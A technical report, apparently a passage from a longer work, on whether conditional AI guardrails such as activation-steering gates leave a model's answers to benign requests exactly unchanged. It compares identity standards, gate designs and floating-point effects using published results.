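# Exact output identity on benign requests as a test of conditional AI guardrails

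## What does it mean for a guardrail to leave an answer unchanged?

A guardrail is any mechanism that developers add to a language model to stop or change dangerous outputs. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get past a model's safety training. Typically, the guardrail assesses the user's prompt, the model's internal state or its response, and then either lets the exchange through or replaces the answer with a stock refusal. A conditional guardrail should act only on dangerous requests. As evidence that it does, developers usually report that the model's average scores on standard tests are about the same as those of the base model, meaning the same model without the guardrail. A stricter test is to check whether every benign request gets exactly the output that the base model would have given.

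Suppose a user asks for two countries that use the euro. The base model answers "France and Germany". With a guardrail, it answers "Germany and France both use the euro". Both answers are correct, and few readers would consider the difference harmful. But a program that splits the answer at the word "and" to fill two fields of a form would store "France both use the euro" as the name of a country.

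The answers here are invented, but the request comes from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to show that its guardrail lets harmless prompts through. The guarded model did answer, but it wrongly named the European Union as its first country. The illustration compares this answer with the refusal from an unconditional version of the guardrail. It does not include the base model's answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the mistake came from the guardrail or from the model itself, which was small.

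### How a model writes, and where a guardrail enters

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer outputs a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit z a probability proportional to e^z.

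A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, using a random number generator with a chosen seed. The model then runs again on the text with the new token added, so a single different token can change everything after it.

A conditional guardrail has two parts. The gate is the rule that determines whether the guardrail acts, and the intervention is what it then does. The method of Lee and colleagues shows both in one line. It is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's activations during generation, usually by adding a fixed vector:

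h′ = h + f(s) · α · v

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is a vector that pushes the model towards refusal, and α sets the strength of the push. The quantity s measures how closely h lines up with a second vector, which the researchers extracted from examples of harmful prompts. The gate f equals 1 when s passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. When f is 0, the added term vanishes, so h′ equals h and the request follows the untriggered path. A false trigger occurs when the gate turns on for a benign request.

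Some gates never turn fully off. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a learned matrix that maps the activations of benign prompts to a vector close to zero, so those activations stay approximately the same. Whether this counts as leaving the answer unchanged depends on how strictly "unchanged" is defined.

### Four standards of sameness

Four standards are in use, here from the strongest to the weakest:

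- Bit-identical: every number the system computes, including every logit, is the same to the last bit.
- Token-identical: the text is the same token for token, though the numbers behind it may differ.
- Distribution-identical: every possible output has the same probability, though two samples may differ.
- Similar average quality: scores on a set of tests are about the same.

A toy model shows the differences. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "Sure" and "Certainly", and each answer is one token. To answer, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Sure" if the number is below the probability of "Sure". Each row after the first shows a guarded version that meets the named standard and all weaker ones. Except in the bit-identical row, the guarded version fails every stronger standard.

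| System | Logits ("Sure", "Certainly") | Probability of "Sure" | Random number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | Sure |
| Bit-identical | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | Sure |
| Token-identical | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | Sure |
| Distribution-identical | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 | Certainly |
| Similar average quality | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Certainly |

Adding 0.5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the token-identical system writes the same word as the base model for any random number. The distribution-identical system uses one extra random number before it writes, perhaps inside its gate, so it draws 0.90 where the base model drew 0.30. In the last row, the guardrail reverses which word is more likely, but a grader who likes both words equally gives the same score.

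*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of running the same model under greedy decoding and found that every token was identical, although rounding made the logits differ. Because text can match even when the underlying probabilities differ, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measures the two separately, counting the distinct texts that repeated runs produce and recording the largest difference in the probabilities of the top five tokens.

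The standard example of distribution identity is speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a large model check them. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that the large model accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is its own probability for the token and q is the small model's. If it rejects the token, it samples a replacement from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the small model does, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the toy model is the large one, and the small model drafts each word half the time. A drafted "Sure" is always accepted. A drafted "Certainly" is accepted with probability 0.27/0.5 = 0.54, and is otherwise replaced by "Sure". "Sure" therefore comes out with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.73, the same as from the large model alone, although on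 a given run the word may differ from the one the large model would have sampled alone. Developers test for the two properties differently. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared token frequencies statistically over about 21,000 sampled tokens per method, and required an exact match for greedy decoding.

Average quality can stay about the same while much of the text changes. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three models the same school mathematics problems with and without prefix caching, which speeds up processing by storing the processed form of a shared prompt opening for reuse. Between 34% and 47% of the answers changed in wording, but each model's mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one, and a similar or larger number went from wrong to right.

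Each standard implies the next only if both systems use the same decoding rule and handle random seeds the same way. If the bit-identical system in the table drew the random number 0.90, it would output "Certainly" even though no logit had changed. *BlockLock* (2026), a method for making logits repeatable to the last bit, therefore states its guarantee for greedy decoding. It would cover seeded sampling by keeping a separate random-number state for each request.

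Token identity implies distribution identity only if it holds for every seed. Suppose a guardrail moved the toy logits to 2.2 and 1.0, raising the probability of "Sure" to 0.77. With the random number 0.30, both models would still write "Sure", but with 0.75 the base model would write "Certainly" and the guarded one "Sure". Under greedy decoding the two standards coincide, because all the probability is on a single text. Distribution identity implies equal expected scores on any test, though two finite samples will still score slightly differently by chance.

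The literature's terms are looser than these definitions. Verma uses "bitwise replay" to mean identical tokens or output bytes, which this report calls token identity. Exact output identity, in the everyday sense of getting the same text for the same request, is also token identity.

### Two sources of collateral change

Collateral change is any difference that the guardrail makes to outputs on benign requests, good or bad. It can arise in two places: in false triggers, and on the untriggered path, where the gate stayed off and the output differs anyway. The share of benign outputs that change is the sum of the two:

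P(change) = P(trigger) × P(change | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(change | no trigger)

All the probabilities refer to benign requests. When a filter replaces the whole answer with a refusal, nearly every trigger changes the answer, so false triggers contribute an amount close to the filter's false positive rate. Wang and colleagues use that rate to measure how much a guardrail disrupts ordinary users, but it omits any changes on the untriggered path. A guardrail such as AlphaSteer has no off position, so every request counts as triggered, and the probability of a changed answer depends only on how often a nearly-zero push alters the text.

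Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, report most of the values the formula needs. Their guardrail works on models that write out their reasoning before answering. It reads the activations at the third token of the reasoning and, if the gate fires, adds one vector at that token only. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 benign instructions with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 answers. The gate fired on 70 of them (4.67%). The other 1,430 were token-identical to the base model's answers when both were sampled with matched seeds. In this test, therefore, the guardrail changed no answers when the gate didn't fire, and it changed at most 4.67% of answers overall.

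These changes barely affect the average scores from the same test. Refusals of benign requests rose from 5.33% to 5.40%, or from 80 answers to 81. Usefulness, on a scale of 100, fell from 91.96 to 91.86. Since identical answers received identical scores, the whole drop came from the 70 triggered answers, which lost about two points each on average. Zhang and colleagues also varied the gate's threshold, and the share of benign requests on which it fired ranged from 0.73% to 5.93%. The rate of benign refusals was 5.40% at every setting, even though the setting that fired most often exposed about eight times as many ordinary users to an altered answer as the one that fired least.

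The untriggered path can change far more answers than the gate does. In Verma's tests, prefix caching, which is not a guardrail, changed 46.9% of one model's answers. If installing a guardrail changed the same share of answers on the untriggered path, and its gate fired on 1% of benign requests and changed the answer each time, the total share of changed outputs would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.469, or about 47.4%. A perfect gate would lower that only to 46.9%. Some of the changes might occur even without a guardrail, because hardware rounding can vary between two runs of the base model.

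### The case for and against the strict standard

Exact identity is attractive mainly because it needs no judge of quality. Identical texts are equally correct, equally polite and equally likely to break a program that reads them, so nobody has to decide which of these properties to measure. The same comparison works for every task in the test set. Judges are also noisy. When Zhang and colleagues had an automatic safety classifier score the same 819 outputs twice, two of the outputs got different scores.

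Task scores can also miss real faults. In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for faster forms of speculative decoding. They deliberately broke some of their own systems by adding 2 to the logit of every seventh token in the vocabulary once an answer had passed 2,048 tokens. An exact comparison of logits would expose this large distortion at once, but the faulty systems' change in task accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

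Yet Li and colleagues also reject identical output as a test, because sound systems can fail it as well as broken ones. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can swap their order and change the text that follows, even though the system is working correctly. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), 161 of 2,700 texts from speculative decoding departed from the ordinary greedy text. The top two logits were at most 0.023 apart at the points of departure, compared with a median gap of 3.0 over all positions. *MARS* (2026) describes the choice between such tokens as arbitrary, and on that view a test that counts each swap as a failure mostly measures chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that for many safety questions, such as how often a rare bad output occurs, a faithful distribution matters more than a repeatable string.

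A changed answer may also be better. *TERM* (2026), which describes another activation-based defence, shows answers to benign requests before and after the intervention. In one pair, the undefended model added an irrelevant warning when asked about literature, while the defended model asked for the context it was missing. A test for exact identity counts that improvement as a failure, just as it would a needless refusal.

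These objections affect how to interpret a failed test more than whether to run it. An unchanged answer cannot have got worse, so the share of answers that got worse is at most the share that changed. If no answers changed, the guardrail did no harm on those requests, and no one needs to judge answer quality. If some changed, someone has to judge those answers, which for REACT means reading at most 70 out of 1,500.

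## Which guardrail designs leave the model's computation alone when they do not trigger?

REACT can leave most benign answers unchanged because it does nothing to a request unless its gate triggers. Many guardrails have no such off state, because they make a new decision at every token, always adjust the computation slightly, or permanently change the model's weights. The further a design is from a single yes-or-no decision, the weaker its guarantee that benign outputs stay identical.

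### One decision for the whole request

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues in the euro example, decides once per request whether to steer. It uses two vectors, a steering vector v and a condition vector c. To find v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, recorded the activations over these openings, and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They found c by a similar procedure, using 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and as many harmless ones.

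To compare the prompt's activation h with c, the gate projects h onto c, which gives (c·h / c·c) c, and takes the cosine of the angle between h and the projection. This simplifies to

s = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

so s runs from 0, when the two vectors are perpendicular, to 1, when they are parallel. (In practice the researchers also squash the projection with the tanh function, which changes the values somewhat.) A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold on which the gate fires. For one model, Hermes 2 Pro, it picked layer 7 and made the gate fire when s was below 0.048. If c were (1, 0), the activation (0.03, 1) would have s = 0.03 and trigger the guardrail, while (0.10, 1) would have s = 0.10 and pass.

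CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST adds α · v at the chosen layers in every later pass, which affects the whole answer. If the gate stays off, the request passes through the base model's layers, and the only extra calculation is the condition check, whose result nothing else uses. The program can either skip the addition or add 0 · α · v. Both leave h unchanged, because adding zero to a floating-point number returns the same number.

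Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The base models refused 19% to 81% of the harmful prompts, and with CAST they refused 70% to 91%. The base models refused 0% to 5.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.8% to 6.8% when steered with CAST's gate and 46% to 99% when steered without a gate.

These figures give a minimum number of false triggers. With Zephyr Beta, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1 in 500 to 34 in 500. An untriggered request gets the base model's answer, so if the base model gives the same answer each time, at least 33 of those prompts must have triggered the gate. The true number can be higher because a triggered model sometimes answers anyway. Danube 3 Chat, for example, refused only 46% of harmless prompts even when steering was always on. With CAST, its refusals of harmless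 prompts rose by 6 in 500. If the triggered prompts were typical, about 13 false triggers produced those 6 refusals, and the other 7 answers changed without becoming refusals.

*Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) describes another gate of this kind, called FGAS. It takes the outputs of the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and averages them over the prompt. It then reduces the result to fewer dimensions and compares it with the averages for harmful and benign prompts. The gate fires when the result is closer to the harmful average by more than a set margin.

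Their comparison of several guardrails is useful here because it used greedy decoding throughout. SCANS, a gated method, matched the base model's score to the decimal on a knowledge test and a school mathematics test, with all three models tested. These six matches are consistent with the gate never firing on those questions, but they don't prove that the answers were identical. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, SCANS reduced the share that one model answered from 95.2% to 42.0%.

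CAST did much worse on mathematics in the same comparison. With Gemma3-4B, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 24.7%. If the untriggered path was exact, the gate must have fired on at least 60% of the problems, because only a triggered gate could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one example, CAST refused a question about how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie target, saying that the food could cause harm. Lee and colleagues had drawn their harmless training and test prompts from the same collection, and a gate can be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input. A hard gate makes the untriggered path exact, but this does not determine how many requests take that path.

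### Taking the machinery out as well

A gate can also be a separate classifier, as in many commercial systems. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used one to decide whether to apply steering to a request.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the list. The researchers attached one after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini. It had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time. They found a feature that promotes refusal and fixed its value at 12, which changes the rebuilt activation from x̂ to x̂′. The next layer then receives

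x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

where the term in brackets restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If nobody changes a feature, x̂′ equals x̂ and the sum is x, at least in exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the subtraction and the addition, so the result can differ from x in its last bits. If a system leaves out the correction, the next layer gets the approximation x̂ instead.

The autoencoder can therefore change the model's behavior even without steering. O'Brien and colleagues measured this by running the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction but no steering. Accuracy fell from 68.80% to 66.46% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and rose from 82.50% to 85.67% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

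For prompts that the classifier judged safe, the researchers' conditional version was meant to keep the original path and bypass the autoencoder entirely. This removed most of the damage that constant steering had done:

| Setup | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| Autoencoder, no steering | not reported | not reported | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |
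| Always steered | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |
| Steered only if classified unsafe | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% | 65.65% | 84.69% |

Yet the last row doesn't match the first. A complete bypass should reproduce the base model's scores except where the classifier wrongly flags a question. Wrongly flagged questions are unlikely to explain the rise in the mathematics score, because steering cuts that score by more than half. On all three ability tests, the conditional version scores closer to the model with an idle autoencoder than to the base model, though only barely on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This would be expected if safe prompts had still gone through the autoencoder, but it could also come from ordinary variation between test runs. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the conditional version's answers with the base model's,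 prompt by prompt, would have.

### One decision for each token

A prompt can look harmless and still lead to a harmful answer, so some guardrails make a new decision at every token. MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues, uses a classifier that estimates from a token's activation how likely it is to belong to unwanted text. If the estimate is above a limit, MERA makes the smallest change that brings it down to the limit. For a linear classifier with score z = w·h + b and a limit z*, that change is

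h′ = h − max(0, z − z*) · w / |w|²

A token on the safe side of the boundary has z below z*, so the maximum is 0 and h stays the same. For example, if w = (1, 0), b = 0 and z* = 0, the activation (−0.5, 2) is unchanged, while (0.8, 1) moves to (0, 1).

The gate leaves the safe token's activation unchanged at that point, but steering earlier tokens can still affect it. In each layer of the model, attention gives every new token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens before it. The model stores these vectors and reuses them for every later token. If steering one token changes a number in its stored vector by 0.5, and a later token gives that vector a weight of 0.1, the later token's average shifts by 0.05, even though the gate never fired on the later token. Like a rounding difference, such a shift can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied candidates for the next token.

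A single steered token near the start can change nearly the whole answer. If the gate fires only on the 20th token of a 500-token answer, it steers 0.2% of the tokens, but the 480 that follow can all differ. The changed text can also trigger the gate in places where the base model's text would not have.

Deciding at every token also gives a guardrail more chances to trigger falsely. If the gate fires on one benign token in a thousand, independently each time, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no steered token is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The guardrail would therefore steer at least one token in about 39% of answers. At a false trigger rate of 1% per token, fewer than 1% of answers would contain no steered token. In real text, triggers probably cluster in certain answers, which would leave more answers free of steering. REACT avoids the repeated risk by deciding only once.

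Researchers sometimes disagree about which kind of gate a method has. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe CAST as a token-level gate that compares the current activation with the condition vector. In their appendix, Lee and colleagues describe a version that checks once, on the prompt. The difference matters for exact outputs because the token-level version could stay off during the prompt and still change the answer partway through.

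### Gates that turn down but not off

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, give the rule as a blend of the original activation and a steered one:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T can be any steering method. If it adds a fixed vector, so that T(h) = h + λ · v, the rule reduces to h′ = h + g(h) · λ · v. This has the same form as CAST, but the gate g can now take any value between 0 and 1. DSAS applies it to each token at each steered layer, using the sigmoid function:

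g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

The researchers fitted θ and b for each layer from just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. A score θ·h + b of −4 gives a gate value of 0.018, and a score of −10 gives 0.000045. No finite score gives exactly 0, although a computer will round a small enough gate value to 0. A benign request therefore gets a weakened push at every token.

The strength of the push depends on the classifiers, which correctly classified between 76% and 80% of 600 held-out comments, depending on the model. A classifier that has learned nothing useful gives values around 0.5, so DSAS behaved like ordinary steering at about half strength when the researchers added heavy noise to the training data. A soft gate that fails in this way affects every request, whereas a hard gate that fails on a few requests affects only those.

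One of the paper's examples shows how the weak push can change a benign output. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and had it continue a story that began "Once upon a time". The base model wrote about an old man in a forest who had two sons. With two of the three steering methods, the DSAS version gave the old man many children instead, and with the third it gave him many friends. Without DSAS, one method continued the story with a remark about programming. The researchers describe the DSAS versions as close to the original, which is fair for subject and style, but none of them matches its text. Sampling may account for some of the difference.

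DSAS combined with one of the steering methods also raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences from 13.65 to 14.16. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It depends only on the probability the model gives each token, so those probabilities must have changed on at least some of these harmless sentences. The researchers had chosen the strongest protection that kept the rise within 5%, and a weaker setting would presumably have changed less.

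Accepting these changes can allow a larger reduction in toxicity. In the same experiments, CAST barely changed Gemma 2 2B's MMLU accuracy, which went from 53.08% to 53.07%, but it reduced the toxicity score only from 18.53% to 14.07% because its gate often failed to fire. DSAS reduced the toxicity score to 3.48%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 51.78%. A developer who mainly wants less toxic text might well prefer DSAS, even though it never switches off completely.

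A gate may be able to turn fully off without making the guardrail perform worse. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version of DSAS whose gate uses the ReLU function, max(0, θ·h + b), instead of the sigmoid. This gate is fully off whenever the score θ·h + b is zero or below. In their main comparison, the ReLU version kept slightly more MMLU accuracy than the sigmoid version on all three models and had lower toxicity on two of them.

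The ReLU version still applies a gate at every steered layer for every token. With 28 steered layers and a 300-token text, all 8,400 gates must be off for the request to pass through unchanged. The training method penalises changes to the average activation of harmless sentences, which encourages small gate values but doesn't force them to zero.

### Gates on single dimensions

GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, goes further and decides which of the numbers in an activation to change. These researchers call each of the numbers a neuron. The rule multiplies the steering vector by two masks made of zeros and ones:

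h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and g is a gate from another method, either CAST or DSAS. The mask m₁ is fixed in advance and keeps only neurons whose values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted text. For each neuron, the researchers estimated the probability that a value from unwanted text is higher than one from wanted text. With 700 examples of each kind, the mask keeps a neuron only if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

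The second mask, m₂, changes from token to token. It models a neuron's values in wanted and unwanted text as two bell curves and opens only when the current value fits the curve for unwanted text better.

A neuron keeps its exact value when its mask is closed, but the next layer multiplies the whole activation by a matrix, which mixes the changed neurons with the unchanged ones. The activation stays the same only if all of the masks are closed, which is very unlikely. If a neuron only just passes the first test, with a probability of 0.61, and its two bell curves have equal widths, they overlap so much that 42% of values from wanted text fall on the unwanted side. Even at a probability of 0.9, the share is 18%. With 50 independent neurons at 0.9, the chance that all masks are closed for a given benign token is 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000.

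Whether GAPS leaves the computation exactly unchanged therefore depends on the gate it is combined with. If a CAST gate is off, g is 0 and nothing changes. With the sigmoid gate of DSAS, GAPS changes fewer numbers than DSAS alone would, but it usually changes some.

The masks seem to make steering more efficient. The base Gemma-3 4B model gave toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. With limits on how much general ability the model could lose, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST reduced it from 3.70% to 2.14%. In the CAST comparison, perplexity on Wikipedia was 16.06 for the base model, 15.88 with CAST, and 15.70 with CAST and GAPS. Lower perplexity is better, so adding GAPS improved the model by the usual measure of quality, but it also moved the model further from the base model.

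### Edits built to vanish on benign inputs

Sheng and colleagues apply AlphaSteer's learned matrix, Δ, to every request:

h′ = h + λ · Δ · h

The goal is for Δh to be zero when h comes from a benign prompt and close to a refusal vector r when h comes from a malicious one.

To get the first property, they collect activations from the last token of many benign prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H. They then find every direction u perpendicular to all of these activations, so that u·h = 0 for each column h. These directions form the null space of H. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so PH = 0. The researchers require Δ to have the form MP, where M is a learned matrix. Then ΔH = MPH = 0 for any M.

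For the second property, they choose M by least squares so that every malicious activation in the training set maps as nearly as possible to r. Since the target is always the same vector, their formula for the solution simplifies. All of its outputs are multiples of r, and the rule becomes

h′ = h + λ · (w·h) · r

for some fixed vector w in the null space. AlphaSteer is thus closely related to CAST and DSAS. It adds one refusal vector, with a strength w·h that depends on the activation. The strength is zero only when h is exactly perpendicular to w.

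This form also shows why the guarantee is limited to the data used to fit it. Any new activation can be written as h = p + n, where p is a linear combination of the benign activations in H and n is perpendicular to all of them. Since w·p = 0, the strength of the push is w·n. The push disappears for new prompts whose activations are linear combinations of those in H. For any other benign prompt, n can produce a push along the refusal vector.

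Suppose activations have three dimensions and the benign ones used for fitting are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The null space is then the third axis. Let the refusal vector be r = (1, 1, 0) and the one malicious example be (1, 1, 2). The vector w = (0, 0, 0.5) gives the malicious example the full strength of 1 and both benign examples a strength of 0. A new benign prompt has the activation (1, 0.01, 0.002), whose third number is tiny but not zero. Its strength is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, so with λ = 1 the guardrail adds (0.001, 0.001, 0) to the activation.

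Adding benign examples extends the guarantee to more prompts, but it also shrinks the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to every benign activation. If each activation has d numbers, d or more examples will normally span the whole space and leave no such direction. Sheng and colleagues expect many more examples than dimensions. Unless the activations lie in a smaller subspace, a working version must then accept directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which slightly changes the activations even on the prompts used for fitting.

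The fitted activations also come only from the last token of each prompt. If a system applies the edit to other tokens, including those of the answer, the constraint guarantees nothing about them.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested AlphaSteer as a way to reduce toxicity. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose by between 3.5% and 4% on each of three models, which shows that the edit was not zero on ordinary text. The test doesn't show how small the effect could be, because they had again chosen the strength that gave the most protection within a 5% limit.

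### Why a tiny edit is not a zero edit

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding sometimes erases a very small edit. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format that stores a number as a sign, a power of two and seven binary digits after the leading one. Neighbouring values in this format are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) apart between 1 and 2, but only 2⁻¹⁴ (about 0.00006) apart between 1/128 and 1/64.

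In the AlphaSteer example, the push of (0.001, 0.001, 0) changes the second number of the activation but not the first. The first number is 1, and adding 0.001 gives 1.001. The nearest values the format can store are 1 and 1.0078, so the result rounds back to 1. The second number is 0.01, which the format stores as about 0.01001. Adding 0.001 moves it to about 0.01099, which is 16 storable values away.

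Rounding erases an edit only if the edit is less than about half the spacing between representable values near the number it is added to, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of that number. A real activation holds thousands of numbers, and some are always close to zero. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers that follow a standard normal distribution, and a guardrail adds 0.001 to each. Rounding erases the edit for numbers of magnitude 0.5 or more, but the other 38%, about 1,570 numbers, change. If the edit is ten times smaller, about 100 numbers still change. A sigmoid gate with a value of 0.0001 and a push of size 1 would produce this smaller edit at a single token in a single layer.

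Under greedy decoding, a model with a soft guardrail may still produce the same tokens as the base model on many benign requests, because near-ties between tokens are uncommon. But the update rule doesn't guarantee this, and a long answer contains many places where the gap between the top two tokens' scores might be small enough for the guardrail to change which one is chosen.

### Retrained weights

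Developers more often make a model refuse dangerous requests by training it further, which changes its weights. A layer that multiplied its input x by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + D, where D is the change from training. For the same input, the layer's output changes by Dx. Every request passes through the new weights, so this design has no separate path for requests that don't trigger the guardrail.

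AlphaSteer's rule, h + λΔh, is the same as multiplying every activation by the fixed matrix I + λΔ, where I is the identity matrix, so it works like an extra layer with its own weights. The null-space idea came partly from earlier research on editing weights, where it keeps the edit's effect, Dx, at zero for a chosen set of inputs. As with AlphaSteer, the guarantee covers only combinations of the chosen inputs.

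Here too, rounding erases only some of the changes to the weights. The values that bfloat16 can store near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would erase a training change of 0.00001 to a weight of that size. The model would stay the same only if rounding erased the change to every weight, and then the training would have had no effect.

A developer who retrains a model to add a guardrail can still leave the original model's computation unchanged on some requests by keeping both sets of weights. A classifier sends each suspicious request to the retrained model, and the original handles every request the classifier doesn't flag. This takes more memory, and the protection then depends on the classifier.

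The result of an output identity test also depends on which model counts as the original. Phi-3 Mini had already had extensive safety training before O'Brien and colleagues added their autoencoder. A perfect bypass would restore the safety-trained model's answers, but it would not show how the earlier training had changed answers to benign requests.

### The designs compared

The table lists the strongest standard each design can guarantee on benign requests, assuming that the base model always produces the same numbers when run twice on the same request. No design's strongest guarantee is token identity or distribution identity. Each guardrail either leaves every number unchanged or shifts the probabilities, in which case the text stays the same only if the shift is too small to change which tokens are chosen.

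| Design | Examples | What a benign request passes through | Strongest standard guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate per request | CAST, FGAS, a full autoencoder bypass | The base model, plus a check that changes nothing | Bit-identical if the gate stays off |
| Hard gate per token | MERA | The base model, plus a check at every token | Bit-identical if no token triggers the gate |
| Soft gate that can reach zero | DSAS with ReLU | A check at every token and steered layer | Bit-identical if every gate is exactly zero |
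| Gate per dimension | GAPS | The other method's gate, then masks on the steering vector | Bit-identical if the other gate is off or every mask is closed |
| Soft gate that never reaches zero | DSAS with a sigmoid | A weakened push at every token | None; similar average quality is the aim |
| Always-on edit | AlphaSteer | A push that is close to zero on familiar inputs | None; similar average quality is the aim |
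| Retrained weights | Safety training | The changed weights | None; similar average quality is the aim |

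## Can identical outputs be proved, and what must the proof assume?

A developer can prove in a few lines that a hard gate that isn't triggered leaves the model's answer unchanged. The proof works for a model of any size because it doesn't depend on what the model computes. But several of its assumptions can fail in ordinary serving software.

### The proof

The text so far, the vectors stored for attention, and the state of the random number generator together determine a model's next token. These three make up the state Sₜ. One step of the base program computes the logits from Sₜ, picks a token and produces the next state, Sₜ₊₁.

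Suppose that the base program and the guarded program start in the same state S₀, and that the gate stays off. If both are in state Sₜ, the guarded program performs the same operations on the same numbers as the base program. It therefore gets the same logits, makes the same random draw and picks the same token, and both programs move to the same Sₜ₊₁. Since they agree at the start, and agreement at one token guarantees agreement at the next, they agree through the final token, and the two answers are bit-identical.

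The argument also applies to the part of an answer generated before a per-token gate first fires. If the gate first fires at token 200, the first 199 tokens match the base model's.

The proof makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both programs start in the same state | An earlier triggered turn left steered vectors in storage |
| The gate stays off throughout | A per-token gate fires late in the answer |
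| With the gate off, both programs perform the same operations on the same numbers | The guardrail multiplies its push by zero instead of skipping it, or splits one operation into two |
| The gate changes nothing else that the model uses | The gate draws from the model's random number generator |
| The base program always computes the same numbers from the same state | Rounding varies with the other requests in the batch |

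### Masks instead of branches

The simplest way to write a hard gate is as a branch that adds the steering vector if the gate fires and skips the addition otherwise. Fast serving software makes this difficult. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, compiles each layer and records the resulting operations as a CUDA graph. The graphics processor (GPU) can then replay the graph without waiting for instructions, but each replay repeats the same operations at the same memory addresses.

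*PreFT* (2026) adapts models with edits that can apply only while the model processes the prompt. It explains that an ordinary Python branch would break vLLM's compilation, so its program prepares a mask of the positions to edit in advance, and the compiled code reads that mask.

Steering tools for vLLM face the same constraint. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that builds the steering operation into the CUDA graphs by default. The plug-in can also use hooks, functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point, but only in a slower mode without graphs. Each request can override the steering settings, including the strength. A request that needs no steering can therefore still pass through the steering operation, with settings meant to make it do nothing.

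*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) lets several such tools share one vLLM server. Each tool checks a table, which has one bit per request-tool pair, to find which requests it may act on. The paper's example is a version of CAST that checks the condition at layer 12 and adds the refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. This version stores a separate check result for every token, so the proof requires the gate to stay off at every token.

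Blum and colleagues report that, without steering tools, their system's outputs match those of ordinary vLLM token for token. This supports the claim that the platform itself is harmless. The comparison doesn't test the case the proof covers, in which a steering tool is active but its gate stays off.

Whether a mask leaves an activation h unchanged depends on how the code applies the mask. When the mask is off, a selection operation copies h bit for bit. Multiplying the edit by zero usually has the same effect, with two exceptions in floating-point arithmetic.

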